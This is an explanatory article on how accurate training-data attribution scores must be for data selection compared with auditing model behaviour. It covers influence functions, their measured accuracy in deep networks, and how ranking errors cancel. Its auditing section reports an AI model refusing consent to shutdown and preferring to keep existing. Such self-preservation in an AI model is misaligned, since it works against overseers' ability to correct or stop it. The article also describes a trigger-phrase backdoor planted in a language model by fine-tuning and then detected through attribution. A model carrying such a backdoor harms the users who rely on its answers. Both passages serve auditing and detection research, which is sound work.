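# How reliable attribution scores must be for data selection and for auditing

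## What is an attribution score, and what do selection and auditing ask of it?

Training data attribution estimates how training examples affected a machine learning model's behaviour. A model's abilities and faults come largely from its training data, and a large language model may have learned from billions of passages, far more than anyone can read. An attribution method gives each passage an attribution score, a number that estimates its effect on one chosen behaviour, such as the probability of a particular answer. According to *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the sign of the score is usually read as showing whether the example strengthened or opposed the behaviour, and the size as showing how strongly.

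Developers use attribution scores to choose data that will improve the next model. Investigators use them to explain an existing model's behavior by tracing it to the data behind it. Both start from the same sorted list, but they may not need it to be equally accurate. A developer assembling a training set of thousands of examples can tolerate many ranking errors, but an investigator who says that one document taught a model to deceive has to be right about that document.

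### The leave-one-out effect and the influence function

The obvious way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and see how the model's behaviour changes. This change is called the leave-one-out effect. Researchers usually measure the behaviour as a loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. A language model has a high loss on a text when it gives that text a low probability. The output or test example under study is called the query. If removing a training example raises the loss on the query, that example was helping.

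Retraining a model once for every example is out of the question for anything large. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into deep learning a shortcut that statisticians had worked out decades earlier. Instead of deleting an example z, they changed its weight slightly. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let n be the number of training examples. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss as small as possible. Now add a little extra weight ε to z and write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise

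(1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives the original model, and setting ε = −1/n is equivalent to removing z, because the extra term then exactly cancels z's share of the average.

At a minimum the slope of this whole expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0, so the parameters move at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

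To turn a movement of the parameters into a change in the query's loss, multiply by the query's gradient:

influence of z on the query = −∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example, a list with one entry per parameter that gives how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. ∇L(query) is the same list for the query, and the transpose ᵀ turns it from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse H⁻¹ converts the gradient of z into a change in the parameters. For a gradient of a given size, this change is small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large where it is nearly flat. Koh and Liang describe this effect as the resistance of the other training points. In a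 model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, they found that leaving out H⁻¹ made every training image of a 7 look helpful for recognising another 7, when many of them were harmful.

The formula gives the effect of adding weight to an example, so a helpful example gets a negative value. *ZOIF* (2026), a recent method for selecting language-model data, therefore sorts its values from smallest to largest to put the most beneficial examples first. Multiplying the formula by −1/n gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect, which is positive for a helpful example. The scores below follow that convention.

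For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss on an example is half its squared distance from θ. Training sets θ to the mean of the examples, 3. If the query is the number 5, the loss gradient is 3 − z for a training example z and 3 − 5 = −2 for the query, and H is 1.

| Example removed | True leave-one-out effect | Influence estimate |
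|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.11 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −0.61 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +2.50 | +1.5 |

The estimates put the four examples in the right order, and the largest of them is 40 per cent too small. Somebody choosing which examples to keep loses nothing by the error. Somebody who wants to know how much the model's performance on the query depends on the 6 gets a poor answer. (The error is this large because a quarter of the data is not a small change. With a million examples it would all but vanish.)

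The derivation holds if the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and training has reached that point. Neural networks meet neither condition. Their loss has many low points, developers usually stop training before reaching any of them, and H may have no usable inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard fix, which replaces H with a better-behaved approximation and adds a small constant along its diagonal. The resulting formula approximates the effect of adjusting the existing model to fit z better or worse, with a penalty for moving away from its current weights and outputs, rather than the effect of retraining from scratch. The match between this and the leave-one-out effect has to be measured, and for deep networks it has often been poor.

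### Cheaper scores, and dearer ones

For a model with billions of parameters, even the repaired formula takes a lot of compute, mostly because it needs a gradient for every training example. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* that computing those gradients takes about as much compute as pre-training the model. Compressing each gradient to about 16,000 numbers and storing it avoids recomputing it for later queries, but this requires roughly a petabyte of storage for 60 billion sequences and loses an unknown amount of accuracy.

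Other methods simplify further. Gradient similarity drops H⁻¹ and measures only whether the training example and the query push the parameters in the same direction. Trajectory methods such as TracIn add up that similarity over checkpoints saved during training, so the score reflects the example's effect at each stage. TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a simple linear model in its gradients, for which the influence calculation is well behaved, and compresses the gradients at random. Comparing the model's internal representations of two texts takes even less compute. This finds similar examples readily, but they are not necessarily the ones whose removal would change anything.

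Some attribution methods take a lot of computation. Unrolled differentiation works backwards through every step of a training run to compute how the final behaviour depends on each example's weight. The datamodels method instead trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits the scores that best predict each model's output from the list of examples it was trained on. Park and colleagues regard this method as something like an oracle for attribution, but one that may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models.

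### Selecting data

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of data selection. The researchers searched a pool of about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples for those that would teach a language model a particular skill. They defined the skill with a reference set. One such set had 285 exam questions across 57 subjects, and another had nine questions, each in a different language.

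They first fine-tuned a model on a random 5 per cent of the pool, saving a checkpoint after each of four passes. At every checkpoint they computed the update that each candidate would cause and compressed it to 8,192 numbers. They also averaged the gradients of the reference examples within each subtask. A candidate's score for a subtask was the cosine similarity between its update and that subtask's average gradient, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. They ranked candidates by their highest score on any subtask and trained a new model on the top 5 per cent, about 13,500 examples.

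This procedure requires little of any individual score. The cosine measures only the angle between two lists of numbers, not their magnitudes, so it does not estimate the size of any change in loss. Xia and colleagues chose it deliberately because long answers have smaller average gradients. Without the correction, the ranking was biased towards short examples and the selected data trained a markedly worse model. The model that produces the scores can also be different from, and smaller than, the model that trains on the selection. The selection has to be good as a whole, but no individual score has to predict how much a candidate would lower either model's loss.

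### Auditing an output

An audit begins with a model that already exists. Grosse and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this description, though they did not call it an audit. An AI assistant had been told that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. It replied that it did not and would prefer to go on existing. The model might have been repeating something it had read, or something more worrying might have been going on. Grosse and colleagues took the reply as the query and computed its gradient in a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters. They multiplied the gradient by an approximate inverse curvature, compared the result with the gradients of training sequences, and read the sequences with the highest scores.

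The top-ranked passage came from a science-fiction novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks why the crew have to leave. Another described a man close to death in a desert. In a model with 810 million parameters, the same query returned passages about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics, which shared little with it beyond words like "continue" and "existing". Grosse and colleagues concluded from this and similar queries that the larger models' role-playing came mainly from imitating similar material, with no need to assume sophisticated planning.

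This reassuring conclusion depends on the top of the list being right, and it calls for some caution. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the scores came from a pretrained model. The search covered only a fraction of the training corpus, so it probably missed sequences with more influence than those it found. Influence also tended to be spread over many sequences, and in those cases the top ten account for only a small share of it, even if their scores are perfect.

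Such audits could also serve people outside the company that built the model. Cheng and colleagues imagine regulators giving qualified auditors access to run attribution queries, who could then start from a bad answer and find the data behind it without reading the whole dataset. Such an auditor needs a faithful score for each example in the findings, meaning one close to the example's true effect under a stated counterfactual.

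The counterfactual has to be stated because there are several. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, changing its weight slightly, and replacing the whole data mixture, and note that an estimate made for one of these does not support a claim about another. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) compared specifications of influence for finding mislabelled images and found that changing a single component could produce substantially different rankings. An auditor must also decide whether the claim concerns this particular model or the average model that the same data would produce, since training randomness alone makes models differ.

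Selection and auditing also differ in that auditing concerns past training, while selection concerns future training. Matlin and colleagues distinguish an example's historical contribution, which is what it did to a model, from its future data value, which is what it would add to a coming run. Data that built an ability may be useless to a model that already has it, so even a perfectly faithful audit score could be a poor guide to selection.

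Selection and auditing still use the same computation. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that uses one pipeline for choosing training data, filtering out toxic examples and tracing facts to their sources. In each task, a method takes the training examples, a set of reference examples and a model, and returns one score per training example. The pipeline then uses the scores to pick a subset of the training examples, and the tasks differ in what people do with that subset.

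### Measuring agreement

Researchers mostly judge scores against the truth by comparing rankings. Spearman correlation measures how well the ranks of the numbers in two lists agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For m items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, preferred it to ordinary correlation for testing influence estimates because most methods of this kind are meant to put influential examples in the right order.

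One could compute this between scores and leave-one-out effects, but each effect requires retraining a model, and removing one example from a large dataset changes very little. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests predictions about groups of examples. To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, trains a model on each, and records its output on the query. The prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable figure.

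This example uses four subsets, each containing two of the four numbers from before. The model retrained on a subset is the mean of that subset, and the query is still 5. For each subset, one column below shows the sum of the influence estimates, and another shows the sum of the scores from an imaginary worse method, which gives 1, 2, 3 and 6 the scores −1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0.

| Subset | Query's loss after retraining | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of the worse scores |
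|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6.13 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.13 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| 1 and 6 | 1.13 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 3 and 6 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

A lower loss means a better output, so the sums should rise as the loss falls. The sums of the influence estimates rank the subsets in exactly this order, so their LDS is 1, even though the score for the 6 is 40 per cent too small. The worse scores swap the middle two subsets, which puts each of them one rank out. Σd² is therefore 2, and the LDS is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

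If the influence estimates for examples 1 and 2 are swapped, the method ranks those two examples in the wrong order, but the LDS on these four subsets is still 1. Testing more subsets, such as 1 and 3 against 2 and 3, would expose the mistake. But in a real test with hundreds of subsets and many thousands of examples, one wrong score has almost no effect on the LDS. The LDS is a good test of whether scores predict the effect of changing a large part of the data, but a high LDS is weaker evidence about the score of any particular example.

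### The argument

All this suggests an argument about which use will arrive first.

1. In deep networks, attribution scores are inaccurate estimates of what single examples did.
2. Data selection needs only an aggregate ranking over many examples, and such a ranking survives these errors.
3. An audit needs a faithful score for each example it names.
4. So attribution methods become useful for improving capabilities before they become useful for auditing.

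Cheng and colleagues made a similar forecast for different reasons. They expected attribution to speed up capability research in the short to medium term, which might raise large-scale risks, but thought its benefits for alignment would probably outweigh this in the long run. They based this on what AI companies stand to gain and what safety researchers might learn, not on an argument that one use can work with worse scores than the other.

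The first premise has been studied the longest. Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deeper ones, though the methods have changed a great deal since then.

There is some theory for the second. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that treating the model as linear introduces substantial error, but that highly influential examples can still be distinguished from uninfluential ones. *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (2026) proves that if the error in every approximate score is within a known bound, the true top k can be recovered by setting a threshold that far below the cutoff and recomputing exact scores for every candidate above it. Errors in scores far from the cutoff don't change the selection. But the premise requires errors to be scattered or small, and some are neither. In the work of Xia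 and colleagues, the bias towards short answers was an error in one direction across the whole pool, so averaging would not have removed it.

The third premise depends on what the audit is for. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) presents attribution as a possible auditing tool that could trace safety failures to specific content, but notes that most methods often fail to find all the relevant examples. This is a serious defect if the auditor's report has to name documents, but matters less if the auditor only wants a shortlist to check by other means. Auditors may also start from several outputs. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Influence* that attributing from single test examples can favour training data that syntactically resemble the query, which is a fault of the query as much as of the scores.

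The step to the conclusion assumes that selection serves capability and auditing serves safety. Developers also select data for safety when they filter out toxic text or dangerous knowledge. In *Bergson*, the guide to an open-source attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) advise using the most accurate and costly methods for ambitious filtering of biosecurity knowledge, because they consider very high accuracy crucial there. Such filtering is a form of selection, since developers score every candidate document and train on what remains. Yet a roughly correct ranking may not be enough, because even a few dangerous documents that slip through may defeat the purpose of filtering.

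## How accurate are influence estimates in deep networks?

The claim that influence estimates fail in deep networks comes largely from Basu and colleagues, who in 2020 compared the estimates with actual retraining on networks of increasing size. Later researchers have disputed what that comparison measured, and the methods have improved. Scores for single examples are still inaccurate in 2026, but how inaccurate depends heavily on how the model was trained and on which counterfactual the score is supposed to match.

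### The fragility finding

Basu and colleagues began with a network small enough that they could compute its full Hessian and invert it exactly. It had one hidden layer of five units. They trained it for 60,000 steps on the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species, and used the test flower with the highest loss as the query. Then they removed influential training flowers one at a time, trained for another 7,500 steps from the existing parameters, and compared the change in the query's loss with the influence estimate.

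The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay and 0.508 when it was trained without it. A network usually has directions in which its parameters can move with almost no effect on the training loss. Curvature in those directions is close to zero, and the influence formula divides by it. A curvature of 0.0001 multiplies the gradient by 10,000, so the formula predicts a much larger parameter change than retraining produces. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, which adds curvature in every direction. If it adds 0.01, the multiplier drops to 99. Without weight decay, the Iris Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues had to add a small constant to get one.

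The correlation also fell as networks grew, from 0.82 with 8 hidden units to 0.56 with 50. A wide network has more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well. The formula describes the loss near one of these settings, but retraining may end at another. Adding layers also lowered the correlation, and beyond a depth of five the estimated parameter changes were especially far from the real ones. The formula assumes that the slope and curvature at one point describe the loss all the way to the new minimum. Basu and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails sooner where the loss curves sharply, and they found that curvature rose with depth. High curvature can only be part of the explanation, because it causes no error unless it changes along the way.

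They then moved to handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10), and tested the 40 most influential training images for each query. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

| Network | MNIST, highest-loss query | MNIST, median-loss query | CIFAR-10, highest-loss query | CIFAR-10, median-loss query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
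| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The accuracy of influence estimates depends heavily on the query. On a tenth of MNIST, even the small network gave correlations from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. This is probably because a query the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient, so removing an influential example changes its loss enough to distinguish from noise. The loss on a query the model already handles well hardly changes. Weight decay does not reliably improve the estimates. On CIFAR-10, the VGG13 network's correlation was 0.73 without it and 0.63 with it.

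In the small network, the estimates were good for the 100 training images with the highest scores and much worse for 100 images around the 30th percentile. This looks encouraging for audits, because an auditor mostly cares about the highest-scoring images. However, Basu and colleagues chose the top 100 by their estimated scores, so the test could not reveal an image with a large true effect and a low score.

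On CIFAR-100, the correlations were poor. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million images, they were below 0.15 for both queries tested. But the ImageNet result is weak evidence against the formula, as Basu and colleagues found. They measured the ground truth by removing an image and training for two more passes over the data. When they trained for the same two passes without removing anything, the loss on one query fell by 0.679. We would not expect to detect the effect of removing a single image against a change that large. They suggested testing the removal of groups of images instead, an approach later used in the LDS.

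### Faults in the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that much of the problem came from how influence estimates were tested. They ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. Training randomness alone changes these correlations, and Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical tests of the trend.

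In their replication, unlike in the original study, Epifano and colleagues computed influence from only the last layer's parameters and retrained only that layer. With the lower layers frozen, training is close to logistic regression, a convex problem for which the influence formula works well however deep the network is. Their null result on depth is therefore weaker evidence against the original finding than it first appears.

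Two sets of influence estimates can both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 with the true changes in loss, even though one set tracks those changes closely apart from a constant scale and the other is far from them. Nearly all the accuracy figures in this field are rank correlations, so they are little help to an auditor who wants to state how much a document contributed.

They also questioned retraining from the finished model. When they plotted the query's loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the model was leaving the region around the minimum that the formula describes. The effect being measured also shrinks as datasets grow. Removing one flower from Iris changes the weighting of the data by about 0.0066, compared with 0.000016 for removing one digit from MNIST.

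Even so, when Epifano and colleagues tried larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the influence estimates dropped sharply, as it had in 2020. They concluded that the tests were too flawed to provide evidence that influence functions are unfaithful. That is fair, but the tests don't provide evidence of faithfulness either, and an auditor has the burden of proof.

### A different counterfactual

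Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, better explained why influence estimates differ from the results of leave-one-out retraining. They separated the difference into five parts.

Three of these parts are differences between counterfactuals, which Bae and colleagues call gaps. Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum from retraining that starts at the finished model, and the formula only describes the neighbourhood of the finished model. The constant that practitioners add to the Hessian's diagonal penalises moving away from the current parameters, and real retraining has no such penalty. Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining without an example also means training longer on all the others, and in the ImageNet test this extra training overwhelmed the effect of removing the example.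 The other two parts are approximation errors. The formula treats a curved response as a straight line, and the software applies H⁻¹ only approximately.

In logistic regression all five parts were small. In neural networks the three gaps dominated, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. So the formula was a fairly accurate estimate of something, just not of the leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues named that something the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters of the finished model. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

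(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

D measures how far the new model's output on a training input xᵢ is from the old model's output. The middle term rewards a higher loss on z, the example to be forgotten, and the last term penalises distance from the old parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied the standard fix, which is based on this counterfactual, to language models.

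Bae and colleagues removed randomly chosen MNIST training images and compared the influence estimates with all three candidate ground truths. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
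| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations in the first column are about what random scores would give. Small differences among them may not be meaningful, because only 20 images were removed per network, and with so few points a correlation of 0.4 can easily arise by chance. This test is also harder than the one in 2020, which counted only the top-scoring images, because most randomly chosen images have tiny effects. Still, the difference between the first and last columns is far too large to be due to chance.

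Like Epifano and colleagues, they found no strong relationship between depth and any part of the discrepancy. Increasing width even reduced the error from linear approximation. They agreed with Basu and colleagues that weight decay helps.

Researchers may have worried too little about the error from approximating the inverse Hessian. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes this source of error as still underexplored. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) found that directions of low curvature matter greatly for the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. The usual algorithms converge most slowly in these directions, and some methods discard them when compressing gradients.

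Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that tasks like finding mislabelled examples do not need exact retraining. In an audit, someone with a good influence estimate can say that pushing the model to forget a document would weaken the behaviour, but the estimate does not support the stronger and more natural claim that the model would have behaved differently if it had never seen the document.

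### Following the optimizer

Trajectory methods avoid some of these problems by following the actual training run. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how accurate such methods are and where their errors come from. Their ground truth is also narrower. They drop an example z from a single update, at step s, rerun the rest of training with the same data order, and record the change in the query's final loss. If the model sees z in three passes over the data, z is still used in the two passes that don't include step s.

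For plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the gradient, the estimate of this effect is

η ∇L(query, θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − ηₜHₜ)] ∇L(z, θₛ),

where θ_T are the final parameters and the product runs over the steps after s. It is easiest to read from the right. The gradient of z at step s is the push that the example gave to the model. Each factor in the product describes what one later step did to that push. The query's gradient turns whatever is left at the end into a change in loss.

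Deng and colleagues divide the error in influence estimates into three kinds. The formula may describe a training procedure that the developers did not use. It may describe the right procedure but rely on a linear approximation of it. Finally, rounding or hardware quirks may make two otherwise identical runs differ slightly. No formula can fix this third kind of error, but it turned out to matter little.

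The first kind was large, and its main source was the optimizer. Nearly all modern language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Each example changes both averages, which affects later steps, so its effect is no longer proportional to its gradient. Earlier trajectory formulas did not account for this. Deng and colleagues derived one that tracks an example's effect through the parameters and both averages, using roughly three times the memory and compute. The table shows the Spearman correlation between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison for each model.

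| Model | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron on MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Multilayer perceptron on MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

When the perceptron was trained with SGD instead, the older formula scored much higher (0.707 against 0.047 at a learning rate of 10⁻³). So the gain comes from matching the formula to the training run, and the new formula has no general advantage.

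If scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.842 means that the scores put two randomly chosen training examples in the right order about 83 per cent of the time. The figure is 74 per cent at 0.665 and 59 per cent at 0.276, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. These results are a big improvement on the older formula, and at the low learning rates they are good enough for many purposes. But it would be hard to justify naming a single document based on scores with a correlation of 0.276.

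The error that remains after the correction comes mostly from the straight-line approximation, and it grows with the learning rate and the length of training. A higher learning rate makes each step larger, so each step departs further from the line, and a longer run lets errors accumulate over more steps. The new formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly near the end of training, at every learning rate, and was least reliable for examples that the model saw early. More data also makes the estimates less accurate because it adds training steps. At the highest learning rate, GPT-2's correlation fell from 0.734 to 0.327 as the training text grew from about 65,000 to 262,000 tokens (word fragments).

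These runs are tiny, with Llama trained on 512 examples in 64 updates and each language-model correlation covering only 50 training examples. In one of their data-selection runs, Deng and colleagues trained Llama at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, well above any at which they had measured the accuracy of its scores. These results give no evidence that the scores would stay accurate over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a real pretraining run.

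One method estimates each score's error without retraining, which an auditor might find useful. On MNIST, the Spearman correlation between its estimates and the true size of the error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. If that carried over to language models, an investigator could at least tell which scores to distrust.

### Disagreement without error

Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they may estimate different quantities. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* defines an influence by three choices: the behaviour to measure, the intervention on the training example, and the training process that follows the intervention. Changing any of these may change the true influence. The paper calls this specification mismatch and distinguishes it from approximation error, which is the difference between an estimate and the exact value of the quantity it was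 meant to estimate.

To isolate the mismatch, the researchers used logistic regression on pictures of clothing, where there is a single best solution and they could compute most of the quantities exactly. They compared rankings by Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Rankings based on the query's loss and on its logit, the raw score that the model gives the correct class, had a correlation of only 0.408, so they disagreed on about 30 per cent of pairs. They differed because a training example that raises the scores of all classes equally raises the logit but leaves the loss unchanged.

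The training process made an even bigger difference. The correlation was 0.043 between ranking examples by the effect of one gradient step and ranking them by the inverse-Hessian response, in which the model settles into a new optimum. Yet the top 5 per cent of the two rankings had 38 per cent of their examples in common, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance. Rankings that look unrelated overall can still agree on many of the strongest examples, so the low correlation is less of a problem when only a shortlist is needed.

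With all three choices fixed, approximation error followed much the same pattern that Deng and colleagues found. First-order estimates of the loss ranked examples well for small steps but less well for large ones. Estimates of the logit stayed accurate because the logit is linear in this model's parameters.

The choice of behaviour has large practical consequences. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which they had altered to teach the model to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context. They then used TracIn to rank the examples and find the altered ones, and measured each ranking by its average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was 0.105 for a random one. TracIn scored 0.481 when the behaviour was the loss over the whole response, 0.104 (no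 better than chance) when it was the loss over the explanation, and 0.872 when it was the logit of the answer itself. Retraining without the top tenth of this last ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 81 per cent to 5 per cent.

The model, the data and the method were the same each time. An auditor who used only the explanation loss would have concluded that attribution does not work, and a more accurate Hessian would not have changed that conclusion. Much of what Basu and colleagues had earlier counted as error was also a mismatch, between the counterfactual the formula estimates and the one the test measured. The AdamW correction removes a similar mismatch.

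### Tests at larger scale

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a test that does not need leave-one-out effects. They trained pairs of GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on the full corpus and the other on the corpus without the sentences that their filters had matched to a grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the first model had learned the pattern or fact, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

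For the largest model, the best method reached 86 per cent on sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30 per cent on reflexives such as "himself". For facts it reached at most 35 per cent. A plain keyword search found the reflexives perfectly. (They left out unrolling methods such as MAGIC, which promise a closer match to leave-one-out effects but scale poorly to many queries.)

It is hard to say how many of the misses are errors, because the test measures whether a sentence is relevant, not how much it changed the model. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top-scoring sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, and 19 per cent mentioned both.

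The full Wikipedia model gave the right answer for about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. The model trained without the matching sentences still gave the right answer for roughly 400 of these, presumably from indirect evidence or by guessing common answers. Removing every sentence that the filter caught did not change those answers. This is a further difficulty for audits, because even a perfect score could not single out one of those sentences as the cause.

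## When do errors cancel out in a ranking?

A developer choosing thousands of examples can tolerate wrong scores if the errors cancel. Averaging scores across queries shrinks random errors that differ from query to query, but not an error that recurs in an example's score for every query. Selection can also fail when every score is exactly right, because the best individual examples may not form the best set.

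### Noise and bias

Write the score of training example z on query q as

score(z, q) = t(z) + b(z) + e(z, q).

Here t(z) is the example's true effect, which we assume for simplicity is the same on every query. The bias b(z) is an error that is also the same on every query, and e(z, q) is noise drawn independently for each query. Averaging over m queries does not change t or b, but it divides the variance of the noise by m.

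Suppose scores on a single query are unbiased and have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects. With independent noise, the correlation equals σₜ/√(σₜ² + σₑ²), where σₜ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the true effects and the noise. A correlation of 0.3 means that the noise has about ten times the variance of the effects. Averaging over 10 queries raises the correlation to about 0.7, and averaging over 100 raises it to 0.95. If the scores also have a bias that varies between examples as much as the true effects do, but is unrelated to them, the correlation can never exceed 0.71, however many queries the developer uses.

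A bias that is the same for every example does not affect a ranking, since adding 5 to every score leaves the order unchanged. But an audit that reports how much a document contributed would be wrong by that amount.

An auditor with a single output has nothing to average, but one who has collected 100 outputs with the same fault can average the scores across them, as a developer does, as long as the same documents caused the fault in all of them.

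### What a weak ranking is worth

If a developer ranks examples with imperfect scores, the expected gain over random selection is a fraction ρ of the gain from perfect scores, where ρ is the correlation between scores and true effects. This assumes that scores and effects are jointly normal across a large pool, and that the benefit of a selected set is the sum of its members' effects. An example whose score is s standard deviations above average then has an expected true effect ρs standard deviations above average. The top 10 per cent of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean (the height of the curve at the cutoff, 0.1755, divided by 0.1). Perfect scores would therefore gain 1.755 standard deviations per selected example, and imperfect ones gain ρ × 1.755. With ρ = 0.3, the gain is 0.53, or 30 per cent of what perfect scores would achieve. The percentage is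 the same for any cutoff.

An auditor wants to know whether a particular document is among the most influential. If a document's score is in the top 1 per cent, the chance that its true effect is also in the top 1 per cent is the probability that score and effect are both more than 2.326 standard deviations above their means, divided by 0.01.

| Correlation ρ | Share of the possible gain kept | Top 10% by score that truly belong there | Top 1% by score that truly belong there |
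|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 22% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 47% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 69% | 54% |

At ρ = 0.3, which is close to the worst result that Deng and colleagues reported for Llama, about 94 of every 100 examples scored in the top 1 per cent do not belong there. About 20 of the 100 have a true effect below the pool's average. The 100 are still well worth selecting as a batch, because their mean effect is 0.8 standard deviations above average. But an auditor who claims that a particular document scored in the top 1 per cent belongs there would be wrong nearly half the time, even at ρ = 0.9.

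This supports the second premise, but the normal distribution is a strong assumption. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an attribution method for language models, reports that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of the training examples on several datasets. If a few documents have effects far larger than the noise, an auditor can find them even when the correlation over the whole pool is low, so the table is too pessimistic for such cases.

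The noise does not cancel within the selected set, though, because picking the highest scores favours examples whose noise happened to be positive. If each score is the true effect plus independent noise, the selected examples' scores average 1/ρ² times their true effects, with both measured from the pool's mean. At ρ = 0.3, a developer who added up the scores to forecast the improvement would expect about 11 times too much, even though the selection itself was sensible.

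Noise cancels in a group chosen without looking at the scores, such as all the documents from one website. The total effect of k documents grows in proportion to k, but the total noise grows only as √k, so the relative error for 10,000 documents is a hundredth of that for a single document. Scores can therefore be much noisier in an audit that identifies a source than in one that identifies a document, if the scores are unbiased and the documents' effects are additive.

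### Adding up the effects of a group

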